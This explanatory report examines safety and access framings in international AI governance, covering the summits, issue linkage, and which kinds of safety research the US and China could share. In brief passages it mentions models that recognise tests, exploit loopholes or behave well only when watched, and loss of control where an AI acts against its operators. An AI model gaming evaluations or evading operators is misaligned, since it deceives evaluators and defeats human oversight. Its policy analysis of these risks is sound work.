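# Safety framing and access framing in AI governance, and their effects on technical safety cooperation

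## What do safety framing and access framing mean?

International AI governance consists of the declarations, institutions and negotiations through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence together. Its summit series began in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and in July 2026 the United Nations opened a dialogue in Geneva for all its member states. Participants disagree about the main purpose of AI governance. Some think it is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, which is the safety framing. Others think it is to share AI's inputs, its benefits and the decisions about it among more countries, which is the access framing.

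The consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions and showed this split. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Capacity-building means training, infrastructure and institutional help that lets a country develop, use or govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. The ranking shows that the people who negotiate have different priorities from most of the people who advise them, though not how much any group would give up for its first choice.

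The disagreement may affect technical safety cooperation, which means joint or shared work on testing, understanding and controlling AI systems, as distinct from statements of principle. The access framing might draw effort away from this work or make it easier to agree on.

### Framing as a choice of problem

The standard definition of framing comes from Entman's *Framing* (1993). A communicator frames an issue by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the question was worded in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain over a one-third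 chance of saving everybody. Only 22 percent chose the certain option when the same outcomes were worded in terms of deaths.

Experimental findings about framing may not apply to diplomats, who act on instructions from their capitals, and Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. For negotiations, framing can be defined more narrowly as the choice of which problem the talks are meant to solve.

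*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) clearly uses the safety framing. The signatories wrote that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and they cite as a cause that nobody fully understands what these models can do. To address this, they call for safety testing, evaluations and shared research, and they place a particularly strong responsibility on whoever builds such systems.

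At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the signatories recognised "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" so that all countries can develop and use AI for their citizens (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They treated scarcity as the problem and proposed infrastructure, affordable connectivity and a voluntary charter on spreading AI resources as remedies.

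Each declaration includes some of the other's framing. The Bletchley signatories also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, and the New Delhi declaration has a short passage on secure and trusted AI, which relies largely on voluntary, industry-led measures. But the New Delhi declaration never uses the word "safety" or mentions catastrophe, which illustrates Entman's point that frames work through omission. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye appear on the Indian ministry's list of New Delhi endorsers, so a framing belongs to a text or a meeting more than to a government. A single speaker can also use both framings. For example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the Geneva dialogue four priorities, which the research institute IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

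### What safety work consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, especially where the result could be dangerous. Testers might check whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, or how far it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Such tests have become harder to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

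Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It attracts interest partly because, if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its internal activity might reveal this even though its answers will not.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The broader definition includes cases that operators eventually correct, which testers in different countries could learn from.

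The usual argument for international cooperation on AI safety is that harm can cross borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, points out that misuse or malfunction in one place can injure people anywhere. It adds that a few notorious incidents could turn the public against the technology everywhere, which gives even rivals a stake in each other's safety. It compares this situation to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but still work together on aviation safety information and standards. Cooperation could also improve testing. Most testing happens in English, as an essay on African safety research from the Washington think tank Brookings observes, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language.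 Teams of African evaluators could look for such failures.

The argument does not show that every kind of safety work needs every country. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States accounts for about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for about 15 percent. On that measure, the two governments could together cover most frontier development if they were willing. Testing in many languages, or tracing incidents after a model has spread, needs far more countries to take part.

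### Five things that "access" covers

"Access" is a less precise word than "safety". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies used "democratisation" for four different aims: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and a wider say in its governance. In diplomacy, it helps to classify access by what would be transferred, which gives five meanings.

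The first kind of access is to chips and computing power. In a survey of African data scientists reported in the Brookings essay, 1 percent had specialised AI processors on their own premises and 4 percent paid for them through the cloud. The other 95 percent used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. Export controls, which are government limits on selling or supplying strategic goods abroad, affect this kind of access most directly. Here they mainly cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Seger and colleagues note that limits on computing power can also hinder people who want to build or modify a powerful model for harm, so the same chip can support development and also be a safety concern.

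A developer can publish an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, or sell use of the model as a service over the internet. Anyone with enough computing power can run, alter and keep a model whose weights are published. A country that relies on the service can lose it overnight, which cannot happen if it holds the weights. But nobody can recall the weights if they turn out to be dangerous, and their safeguards are fairly easy to remove. Developers can also share weights only with selected users, though this restriction sometimes fails. Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone leaked them within about a week.

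Access also includes skills, which for the New Delhi signatories meant AI literacy, vocational training and the education of public officials. Skills are also part of capacity-building, which is a broad term. UN India's *AI explained* groups digital infrastructure, education, technical expertise and institutions together as things countries need. A capacity-building budget can therefore pay for a data centre, a course in prompting, or training for people who test models for dangerous abilities. Spending on that last kind of training counts towards both access and safety.

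Economic benefits can spread without any of the above. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could use to design toxins. A few licensed researchers could run it under tight control while the medicines reach anyone who needs them. Benefits could also be spread through taxation or a proposed "windfall clause", under which AI firms would bind themselves to give away a meaningful share of any extraordinarily large profits.

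In its last sense, access means a seat where decisions are made. Developing countries took part in the Geneva dialogue with the same standing as everyone else, and the co-chairs afterwards stressed the need to go beyond access to AI and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Giving more people a say could also reduce access to AI systems, because, as Seger and colleagues observe, they might vote to restrict a risky one.

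An evaluator's access to a model is a tool for testing, distinct from these five things despite the shared name. Black-box access lets the tester only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal states and, in the scheme of *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the ability to retrain the model on the tester's own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. The level of access matters because a model's public safeguards can hide what it can do, and because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders mostly get black-box access, and only if the developer agrees.

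A ministry can buy a thousand subscriptions to a model without being any better able to test it for hidden dangers, and a foreign institute might examine a model's internals for a month under supervision without gaining any right to use it. Open weights combine the two kinds of access, since whoever downloads them gets the means both to use the model and to inspect it. The Brookings essay bases its argument on this overlap but also shows its limit, because weights are of little help to a safety researcher who has no processors to run them on.

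### A ladder of cooperation

Governments can cooperate on safety at very different depths, so a claim that cooperation has grown or shrunk means little unless the depth is known. Five levels of depth are enough to sort the cases.

1. Shared words. Governments sign a common statement, as they did at Bletchley and New Delhi.
2. Shared information. They exchange test results, warnings or reports of incidents. Many have little to exchange so far. For the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose co-leads come from Beijing and Cambridge, researchers examined public records in 24 countries and found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30 percent of them.
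3. Shared methods. They agree on how to run a test, or build common tools for it. In July 2026 a Chinese government-linked institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks.
4. Joint tests. Testers from two or more countries examine the same model and compare what they find. Somebody has to let them in, so evaluator access becomes a matter for diplomats.
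5. Binding commitments. Governments accept obligations and some means of checking them. Casper and Mindermann list research on hardware with which companies or states could prove that they are keeping a promise without exposing trade secrets.

Technical safety cooperation, as defined above, starts at the second rung. The rungs are ordered by how much each side has to reveal or give up, but states can skip some of them. Two governments could sign a narrow binding agreement without ever having run a test together. No rung is exclusive to one framing. The New Delhi signatories, in a declaration mostly about access, recognised a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons" of tools and benchmarks, which would belong on the third rung if testers in several countries took it up. The World Internet Conference's definition of coordinated governance includes capacity-building alongside evaluation, verification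 and incident response.

### What governments say and what they do

A framing is a way of presenting a subject, and a government's policies may contradict the framing it uses. In February 2026, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which calls for affordable access. In June it led 34 other nations in backing a statement on AI opportunity, but it also placed an embargo on the latest models of Anthropic, a leading American developer. Kerry argued in a commentary that the embargo "scorches [the country's] hopes to export American AI".

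In *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, Zhang (2026) describes the Chinese approach as starting from development and the American one as starting from security. China emphasizes capacity-building and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Zhang says it still cares about control and technological leverage.

Zhang's word "security" is also ambiguous. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", he was worried about losing a race, not about a model escaping its operators. These worries can lead to opposite policies, because a government that wants to stay ahead has reason to withhold the information that joint testing would require. Restrictions meant to preserve a lead are not safety framing merely because they are restrictions, and if they end a research partnership, the loss should not be blamed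 on access framing.

### The question and its possible answers

Presenting AI governance as a matter of access could crowd out technical safety cooperation by reducing the attention, money, political will or membership available for it. If so, we should see officials and budgets move from testing to training programmes and data centres, and more advanced cooperation projects stall for lack of staff and money.

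Access framing might instead support safety work. Countries that care little about distant catastrophes might join tests or report incidents in exchange for something they want. Negotiators call this issue linkage, which means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. The best-known precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons pledged not to acquire them in return for civilian nuclear technology.

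Alternatively, the framing may have no effect, because companies, national testing institutes and US-China rivalry determine how much cooperation there is, whatever the summits are called. Finally, the effect may depend on conditions such as which of the five kinds of access is on offer and which rung of the ladder is at stake. For example, help with skills might assist joint testing, while a dispute over chips might block it.

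Timing alone is not enough to choose between these answers. If a summit drops "safety" from its title in the same year that a testing programme shrinks, a change of government may have caused both.

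## How could one framing crowd out or support the other?

Access framing, like any framing, can harm or help safety work only through something concrete, such as a meeting's timetable, a budget, the wording of a text or a negotiator's strategy. Several of these could operate at once and in opposite directions. For example, a summit on access might take ministers' time away from testing in the same month that a training programme produces new testers.

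### Routes to crowding out

Summits last only a few days, so when ministers discuss internet connectivity, they have less time for incident reporting. The framing also affects which subjects delegates feel able to raise. Entman gives the example of the American debate before the Gulf War. Political leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first, and tacitly agreed not to press for negotiations between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage left out negotiations, so the option gained few supporters and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. A delegate who raises loss of control at a meeting about affordable computing might also find little support.

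How much a crowded summit agenda harms safety cooperation depends on who does the work. Testing institutes can agree on a common method between summits without involving ministers. They are more likely to need ministers for permission to examine a foreign company's model or for a binding commitment. A crowded agenda should therefore do the most harm to these more demanding forms of cooperation and fairly little to intermediate ones, such as common testing methods.

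Money and expert staff are limited too. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out that the computing power, research funding and specialised talent behind safety work are "rivalrous", meaning that one user's share is unavailable to others, although anyone can use the resulting knowledge without depleting it. An engineer who spends a year teaching evaluation abroad cannot spend that year running evaluations at home. But a programme of rural internet connections employs different people and may come out of another ministry's budget, in which case it takes nothing from safety work. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency have long argued over a similar trade-off between inspections and help with peaceful nuclear uses.

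One aim can crowd out the other only if both draw on the same pool of resources and that pool does not grow when access is added to the agenda. It might well grow, because development agencies that never paid for AI testing could start funding AI training, and some of that training could cover testing.

A third way one framing can affect the other is through the wording of agreements. When a text needs everyone's consent, the government that wants least can hold out for weaker language, and a larger membership is more likely to include such a government. Adding subjects makes it even harder to agree on precise language. *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes a theoretical result by the economist Alberto Alesina and colleagues, in which coalitions that cooperate on too many issues may attract few countries, while coalitions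 that stick to a few issues can be large. A forum that has many members and covers many subjects will probably have to accept less precise agreements.

Trade agreements provide some evidence that a broad agenda can produce empty commitments, even when few parties are negotiating. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, reports a comparison of 14 agreements negotiated by the European Union with 14 negotiated by the United States. The European agreements had almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the World Trade Organization's mandate, such as labour and environmental standards. But many of their obligations had no legal force, which the researchers called "legal inflation".

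A large membership can also blur responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues warn that if the whole world is responsible for safety, the few companies and governments with the most control over advanced AI may be less accountable for it. The same concern applies to a safety summit with a hundred members, so a vague summit text is not in itself evidence against access framing. Growing membership also cannot explain the course of the US–China government talks of 2024 and 2026, which had only two parties.

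Finally, the access framing could crowd out the safety framing through bargaining. If a country would gladly join a test for its own protection but notices that the other participants badly want it there, it can refuse until somebody offers it chips. Blomquist and colleagues observe that governments with advanced AI might also hold back, keeping safety tools private to preserve a technological lead even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. Once each side regards safety work as a concession to the other, a joint test may have to wait for an agreement on export controls, which is much harder to reach.

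### Routes to support

The benefit of involving more countries depends on how their efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues borrow a classification from the study of public goods, which anyone can benefit from without leaving less for others. In "weakest-link" problems, the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is, so basic monitoring has to exist wherever people develop or deploy AI. Common standards depend on the sum of many countries' efforts, since developers could otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Only one team needs to make a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematically proving that software behaves as specified), because everyone else can adopt the result.

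An access agenda that brought in fifty more governments would help with monitoring and standards. It would do little to bring about the breakthrough, and might delay it by spreading scarce researchers more thinly.

Those governments need a reason to take part. Developing countries may fear that safety requirements would slow their access to AI-driven growth. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to the climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that emissions limits would hamper industrialisation. That fear led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention. Access could compensate developing countries more directly, with computing time or training offsetting the burden of licensing rules or incident reporting.

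Compensation of this kind could also reduce free-riding. A country can benefit from other countries' safety work without contributing, because nobody can exclude it from a safer world. Carraro and Marchiori describe a remedy from environmental economics, which is to tie the public good to a "club good" that only members receive. For example, a country that refuses to cooperate on the environment would lose the benefits of joint research and development. The remedy works only if members can withhold the reward, as they can with chips, cloud computing and seats on a governing board. Published model weights would not work because a country can download them without joining.

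However, members of the club might be worse off under this arrangement. Carraro and Marchiori note that linking the two subjects may increase the number of countries protecting the environment but reduce the number that cooperate on technology. In their model, governments must agree unanimously to the linkage, so they may decline even when it would produce more of the public good.

Capacity-building supports safety more directly when it teaches people to test AI systems, but the benefit is delayed. Experienced evaluators have to spend time teaching before their students can find problems, so the same programme could crowd out safety work in its first year and add to it in its fifth. Graduates who lack access to models and processors may never produce a test result.

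The argument from trust is less precise. Critics of climate governance have argued that seemingly neutral international rules can serve as instruments of economic control, and Blomquist and colleagues take this as a warning for AI. A government that helped write the rules and gained something from the arrangement may be more willing to believe that a test for dangerous abilities is not a pretext for denying it technology. This argument is plausible but conceptual, and trust could grow for years without leading to any joint tests.

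### Issue linkage

Compensation and holding back safety are both forms of issue linkage. When Tollison and Willett wrote *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979), most of the well-known cases seemed to involve countries using their power in one area to extract concessions in another. They drew on the economics of exchange to add a rationale based on mutual benefit. If two governments care about different things, each can give way on what matters less to it, and together they can complete agreements that neither would have accepted one at a time.

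*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the lists of issues and parties as things that negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let a powerful party take more. Adding a party can have the same effects. Sebenius cautions that complexity, transaction costs and unforeseen connections may change the expected effects.

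Two invented examples show how combining safety and access in one package can make a safety agreement possible or prevent one. In both, A is a leading AI power and B is a country with few chips. Each number is a state's net gain compared with no agreement, and the gains from safety and access are added together. A state accepts any deal that gives it a net gain above zero.

In the first example, B sees safety rules mainly as a cost.

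| Deal | A's net gain | B's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | +3 | −1 | B refuses |
| Access alone | −2 | +4 | A refuses |
| Safety and access together | +1 | +3 | Both accept |

Each deal fails alone because one side would lose by it. The package passes because A gains 3 from safety and loses 2 by providing access, while B gains 4 from access and loses 1 by accepting safety rules. In principle, A could instead have paid B 2 to accept the safety rules, which would have left each with a gain of 1. Conconi notes that governments rarely settle such matters in cash, and here access works better than money because A loses only 2 by providing it and B gains 4.

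In the second example, B already wants safety, and A has much more to lose by providing access, which might involve chips that A regards as militarily sensitive.

| Deal | A's net gain | B's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | +3 | +1 | Both accept |
| Access alone | −5 | +4 | A refuses |
| Safety and access together | −2 | +5 | A refuses |

If B insists on the package, A walks away, and both lose a safety agreement that they wanted. B's insistence could still be reasonable given what it knows. B gets 1 if it settles for safety alone and 5 if A gives in, so insisting is the better choice on average if B thinks A is more than 20 percent likely to give in. B may well believe this, because it cannot see how much A would really lose by providing access, and A has a strong incentive to exaggerate the loss. Payments between the two states could not make the package better for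 both than safety alone, because A loses more by providing access than B gains. Together they gain 3 from the package and 4 from safety alone.

Linking access to safety helps when one side has no reason of its own to want safety, because access can supply one. When both sides already want safety, linkage adds no reason to cooperate on it and exposes that cooperation to disputes over access. Those disputes don't always prevent a deal. In the second example, if access had reduced A's payoff by only 2, A would have gained 1 from the package and accepted it, though it would have preferred the safety deal alone.

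Real governments will usually want some safety measures and resist others. For example, B might welcome warnings about dangerous incidents but dislike licensing rules for its own developers. It would then make sense to make access conditional on the licensing rules and leave the warnings out of the deal.

The situation is more complicated with many states, because some can make a deal without the others. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, models countries that negotiate over trade and pollution under a rule that no country may join one agreement without the other. The rule is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with the gains from trade. When environmental compliance is expensive, the rule can make a single country prefer to stay out of both agreements. Conconi concludes that one cannot say in general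 whether such rules help. If the model carries over to AI, cheap safety measures such as incident reporting would be good candidates to package with valuable access, while expensive measures might lead countries to reject the whole package.

Linkage can also affect whether states keep their promises. It increases the punishment for breaking one, since a government that hides a serious incident could lose its computing time. But it also increases the temptation, because a state that will lose everything anyway may as well break both promises. According to the theoretical work surveyed by Conconi, these effects cancel exactly when the two issues and the two governments are alike. When the issues differ, linkage can shift enforcement power from one to the other. Cooperation then improves on one issue at the expense of the other, which would be crowding out within a single agreement. In the surveyed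 models, cooperation on both issues can also rise if progress on one makes governments value progress on the other more.

### Evidence on linkage

It is hard to test whether linkage works. Negotiators may add a second subject only when they expect to succeed anyway, and failed talks leave no treaty for researchers to count.

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999 over agriculture, which governments find especially hard to open to foreign competition. Both Japan and Europe opened their farm markets more when an institution tied the farm talks to industrial goods. The explanation is that linkage gives domestic lobbies that would gain from a wider deal a reason to push against the farmers. Offering access might similarly help AI safety if chip makers and cloud companies supported a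 safety agreement because it opened markets to them. But Davis inferred linkage from the institutional setting of the talks and did not record whether anyone made a particular offer.

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) tested whether offers of trade cooperation made agreement more likely in negotiations over European military alliances. Poast used diplomatic histories to identify failed negotiations that would otherwise be missing from the data. Comparing otherwise similar negotiations from 1860 to 1945, Poast found that such an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. The effect falls to at most 23 points after allowing for offers the histories may have omitted.

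Poast later applied the same method to 1815 through 1859 and found that trade offers reduced the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. One likely reason is that governments did not yet value trade agreements much. Only 12 of the 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 included a trade offer, so the exact size of either estimate deserves little weight. The change from a positive to a negative effect is more informative because it suggests that linkage works only when the other side wants what is offered. Offering AI literacy courses may therefore not win agreement from a government that wants chips.

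These studies concern tariffs and alliances, and their results may not apply to AI safety, where it is often unclear what a state has gained or whether it has kept its commitments. Still, they give some reason to think that linkage is not always a distraction.

### Do framings only reflect interests?

A sceptic could say that most of this overstates the effect of framing. On this view, governments with powerful AI industries talk about controlling dangerous systems because they have them, governments without chips talk about access because they want chips, and their language would change if their circumstances did. Entman himself calls the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", because it shows which actors and interests competed to dominate the text. A summit declaration would then simply record who influenced the drafting, and different wording would have changed nothing else.

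A good deal of evidence supports this. Nearly all the Bletchley governments also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which suggests that neither text bound them to much. The American embargo on Anthropic's models suggests the same.

But governments are often unsure of their own interests, especially on a subject as new as loss of control. A government may want safe systems, foreign sales and good relations with developing countries without having decided how much of one it would give up for another. The title of a meeting can then matter, because it helps determine which ministry leads the delegation and which experts attend. A government's digital development ministry would bring different priorities than its national security council.

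*Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001) offers some evidence that how people present an issue can matter separately from any exchange of concessions. The study of Japanese and European trade policy treats issue linkage and legal framing as separate ways to open markets. When governments brought a dispute under international trade law, the law lent legitimacy to arguments for opening markets. AI declarations have no comparable dispute system behind them, so their wording probably has a weaker effect.

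The sceptical view is most convincing for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to sell advanced chips to a rival, which a change in a summit's title is unlikely to alter. It is less convincing for choosing agenda items, assigning staff and designing training courses, where officials have more freedom and nobody powerful may be paying attention. Much technical safety cooperation depends on these smaller decisions.

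### Signs that would tell the accounts apart

Each account implies something that outsiders could look for, although they would often need budgets, drafts and staffing records as well as published declarations.

- If access takes resources from safety, testing should lose staff and money mainly in organisations that took on access. If safety work shrinks everywhere at once, something else is probably responsible.
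- If access makes texts vaguer, safety commitments should weaken from draft to draft as negotiators add access provisions. A safety meeting with just as many members should produce firmer wording. If its text is equally vague, the size of the membership is the better explanation.
- If governments are using safety as a bargaining chip, a government that once accepted a measure for its own sake should begin to demand something for it. Work should resume when it gets what it wants or drops the demand.
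- If access supports safety through compensation, countries should join tests or start reporting incidents after receiving an offer, while similar countries without one stay out. For capacity-building, the number to watch is how many trainees later run evaluations, since attendance figures would look the same either way. Trust would show up, if at all, in governments sharing results that embarrass them.
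- If framings only reflect interests, a change of government or a new shortage of chips should come before the change in language. Cooperation should change just as much in private channels where nobody adopted the new language. And when the same leaders rename a meeting or an institute, and keep its budget and staff, its safety work should carry on as before.

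## Which kinds of AI safety research can rival states share?

When countries do safety research together, some of what they learn can also make AI systems more powerful. Such cooperation is then a form of access, mostly to know-how and sometimes to computing power or models. This may matter little to allies, but it limits what the United States and China are willing to do together.

### How safety research can transfer capability

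RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, describes several ways safety research can serve other purposes. Some techniques have two uses from the start. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and it works equally well whether the raters want loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party or respect for freedom and equality. Developers can also repurpose safety tools, for example by using a test of a model's hacking ability to train it to hack. In a few cases, interpretability findings have inspired model designs that are more efficient but no safer.

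RAND also worries that successful safety research could encourage riskier uses of AI. A more reliable model is more likely to end up in military systems, where its remaining faults could do more damage.

China's researchers would probably discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* likewise treats a smaller gap between the two countries as harmful to US security and the US economy. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts some harm of this kind, and would probably want even America's adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

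The disagreement is partly about which danger is greater. If American developers already use such a technique, giving it to China narrows their lead slightly and makes an accident in China less likely to harm people elsewhere. Sheehan's percentages are only illustrative, and both effects of sharing a real technique would be hard to estimate in advance.

### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare areas of research by how much a state would risk by working on them with a rival. They begin with the reasons rivals cooperate on strategic technology at all. Some dangers cross borders, and some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost too much for one country. Rivals may also want to know what the other is doing. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let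 each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The paper then sets out four risks:

- Joint work could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, including harmful ones.
- It could improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own.
- It could expose secrets about other technology. To estimate the damage that AI-enabled cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know its weaknesses in detail.
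- It could give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues rate these risks for four areas in which governments have started to cooperate or experts have urged them to.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
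| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as companies' safety frameworks or standards for protecting model weights. They score lowest because they mostly record what all parties already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries.

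Verification means checking a claim that somebody has already made, so it tends to reveal less new information than evaluation. For example, a verifier might confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, whereas an evaluator might try to find out what data the developer used. But building verification tools may require detailed knowledge of a rival's hardware, and a partner could insert a flaw in the tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

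Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers and software can serve almost any purpose. A research cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, although partners sharing it would be more likely to notice. Evaluations are sensitive partly because testers need techniques that draw out a model's best performance. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

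The paper concludes that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, but it does not advise rivals to avoid the other two. It does not weigh the benefits of any area, so a riskier project could still be the better choice. Many of the low ratings also assume the partners will avoid sensitive topics. For example, protocols score "minimal" on exposing secrets because negotiators could leave out anything that touches on national security. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the ratings may also miss things Beijing would worry about revealing.

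Casper and Mindermann cite Bucknall and colleagues in their research agenda and are slightly more hopeful, counting certain risk evaluations, as well as verification and risk-management standards, among the areas where developers have little to lose by cooperating. Mindermann worked on both papers, so the agenda is not independent support. A few months before Bucknall and colleagues, RAND had been more cautious. It suggested that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting. All three favour work on protocols, but RAND's advice would seem to rule out joint research on verification tools.

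### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines when it shared nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when efforts to share it failed. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised detonation of a weapon. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues, who cite Ding, explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

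Ding's explanation, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises it, is that sharing a complex technology requires a high degree of trust. The more complex the technology, the less likely a description alone is to be enough. Specialists from both countries then have to work closely together, which risks exposing sensitive information.

In its account of the locks, RAND emphasises that earlier contact between experts helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union, and that the lack of it impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials refused Pakistan partly because they feared that, with better control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to readiness for launch, which could increase the overall danger.

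A handful of cases cannot show how much each factor mattered, but later cooperation with China suggests that contact between experts is not enough. American and Chinese scientists began working together on nuclear matters soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that built on those relationships between 2014 and 2020, and whose main topics included protection against nuclear terrorism. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts still met at the centre in July 2026.

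Ding's explanation implies that rivals can most easily share AI safety techniques that can be fully explained in a document. Perhaps few people outside a laboratory know which techniques these are. The risks of sharing differ between kinds of research, including some that Bucknall and colleagues did not rate.

### Evaluations

Rival states could share evaluation methods that apply to any subject, such as software for running tests and ways to detect whether test questions were in a model's training data, which inflates its score. They could also help each other test models in more languages. Little of this would help anyone build a more dangerous system, and the same is true of tests for false or biased content. Sharing methods in these areas is realistic. So is joint testing if the testers choose models with published weights, because then no company has to give a rival state's officials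 access to its systems.

Tests for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities are harder to share. The questions may contain specialist knowledge about pathogens or software flaws, and a developer who wants the dangerous capability can use a reliable score to measure progress towards it. Sheehan still considers methods of testing for dangerous capabilities one of the most valuable things the two countries could exchange, and suggests that they discuss broader approaches if the technical details are too risky. For example, they could tell each other which dangers they test for and what result would stop a release, while keeping the questions secret.

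A joint test of an AI model would count as shared information, one step below shared methods on the ladder of cooperation. Such tests are realistic between allies, as the American and British institutes have shown, but much less so between rivals. Secure computing environments might eventually change this, because early trials suggest that they can keep test data private. One country might then run its test questions on another's model without revealing them.

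Joint tests also need organisations that can carry them out. China had no official national counterpart to the American and British institutes when RAND published its commentary in January 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as one, began work the following month (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if governments lack agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise next steps.

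### Interpretability

In interpretability, researchers would exchange methods for studying a model's internal activity and findings about particular models. The main risk is that a finding leads to a better design. A developer that can do more with the same chips can partly make up for hardware it cannot buy, so sharing an interpretability result could weaken export controls. RAND knows of only a few discoveries that led to more efficient designs, but officials cannot easily screen out risky projects because it is hard to tell in advance which ones will lead to such a discovery.

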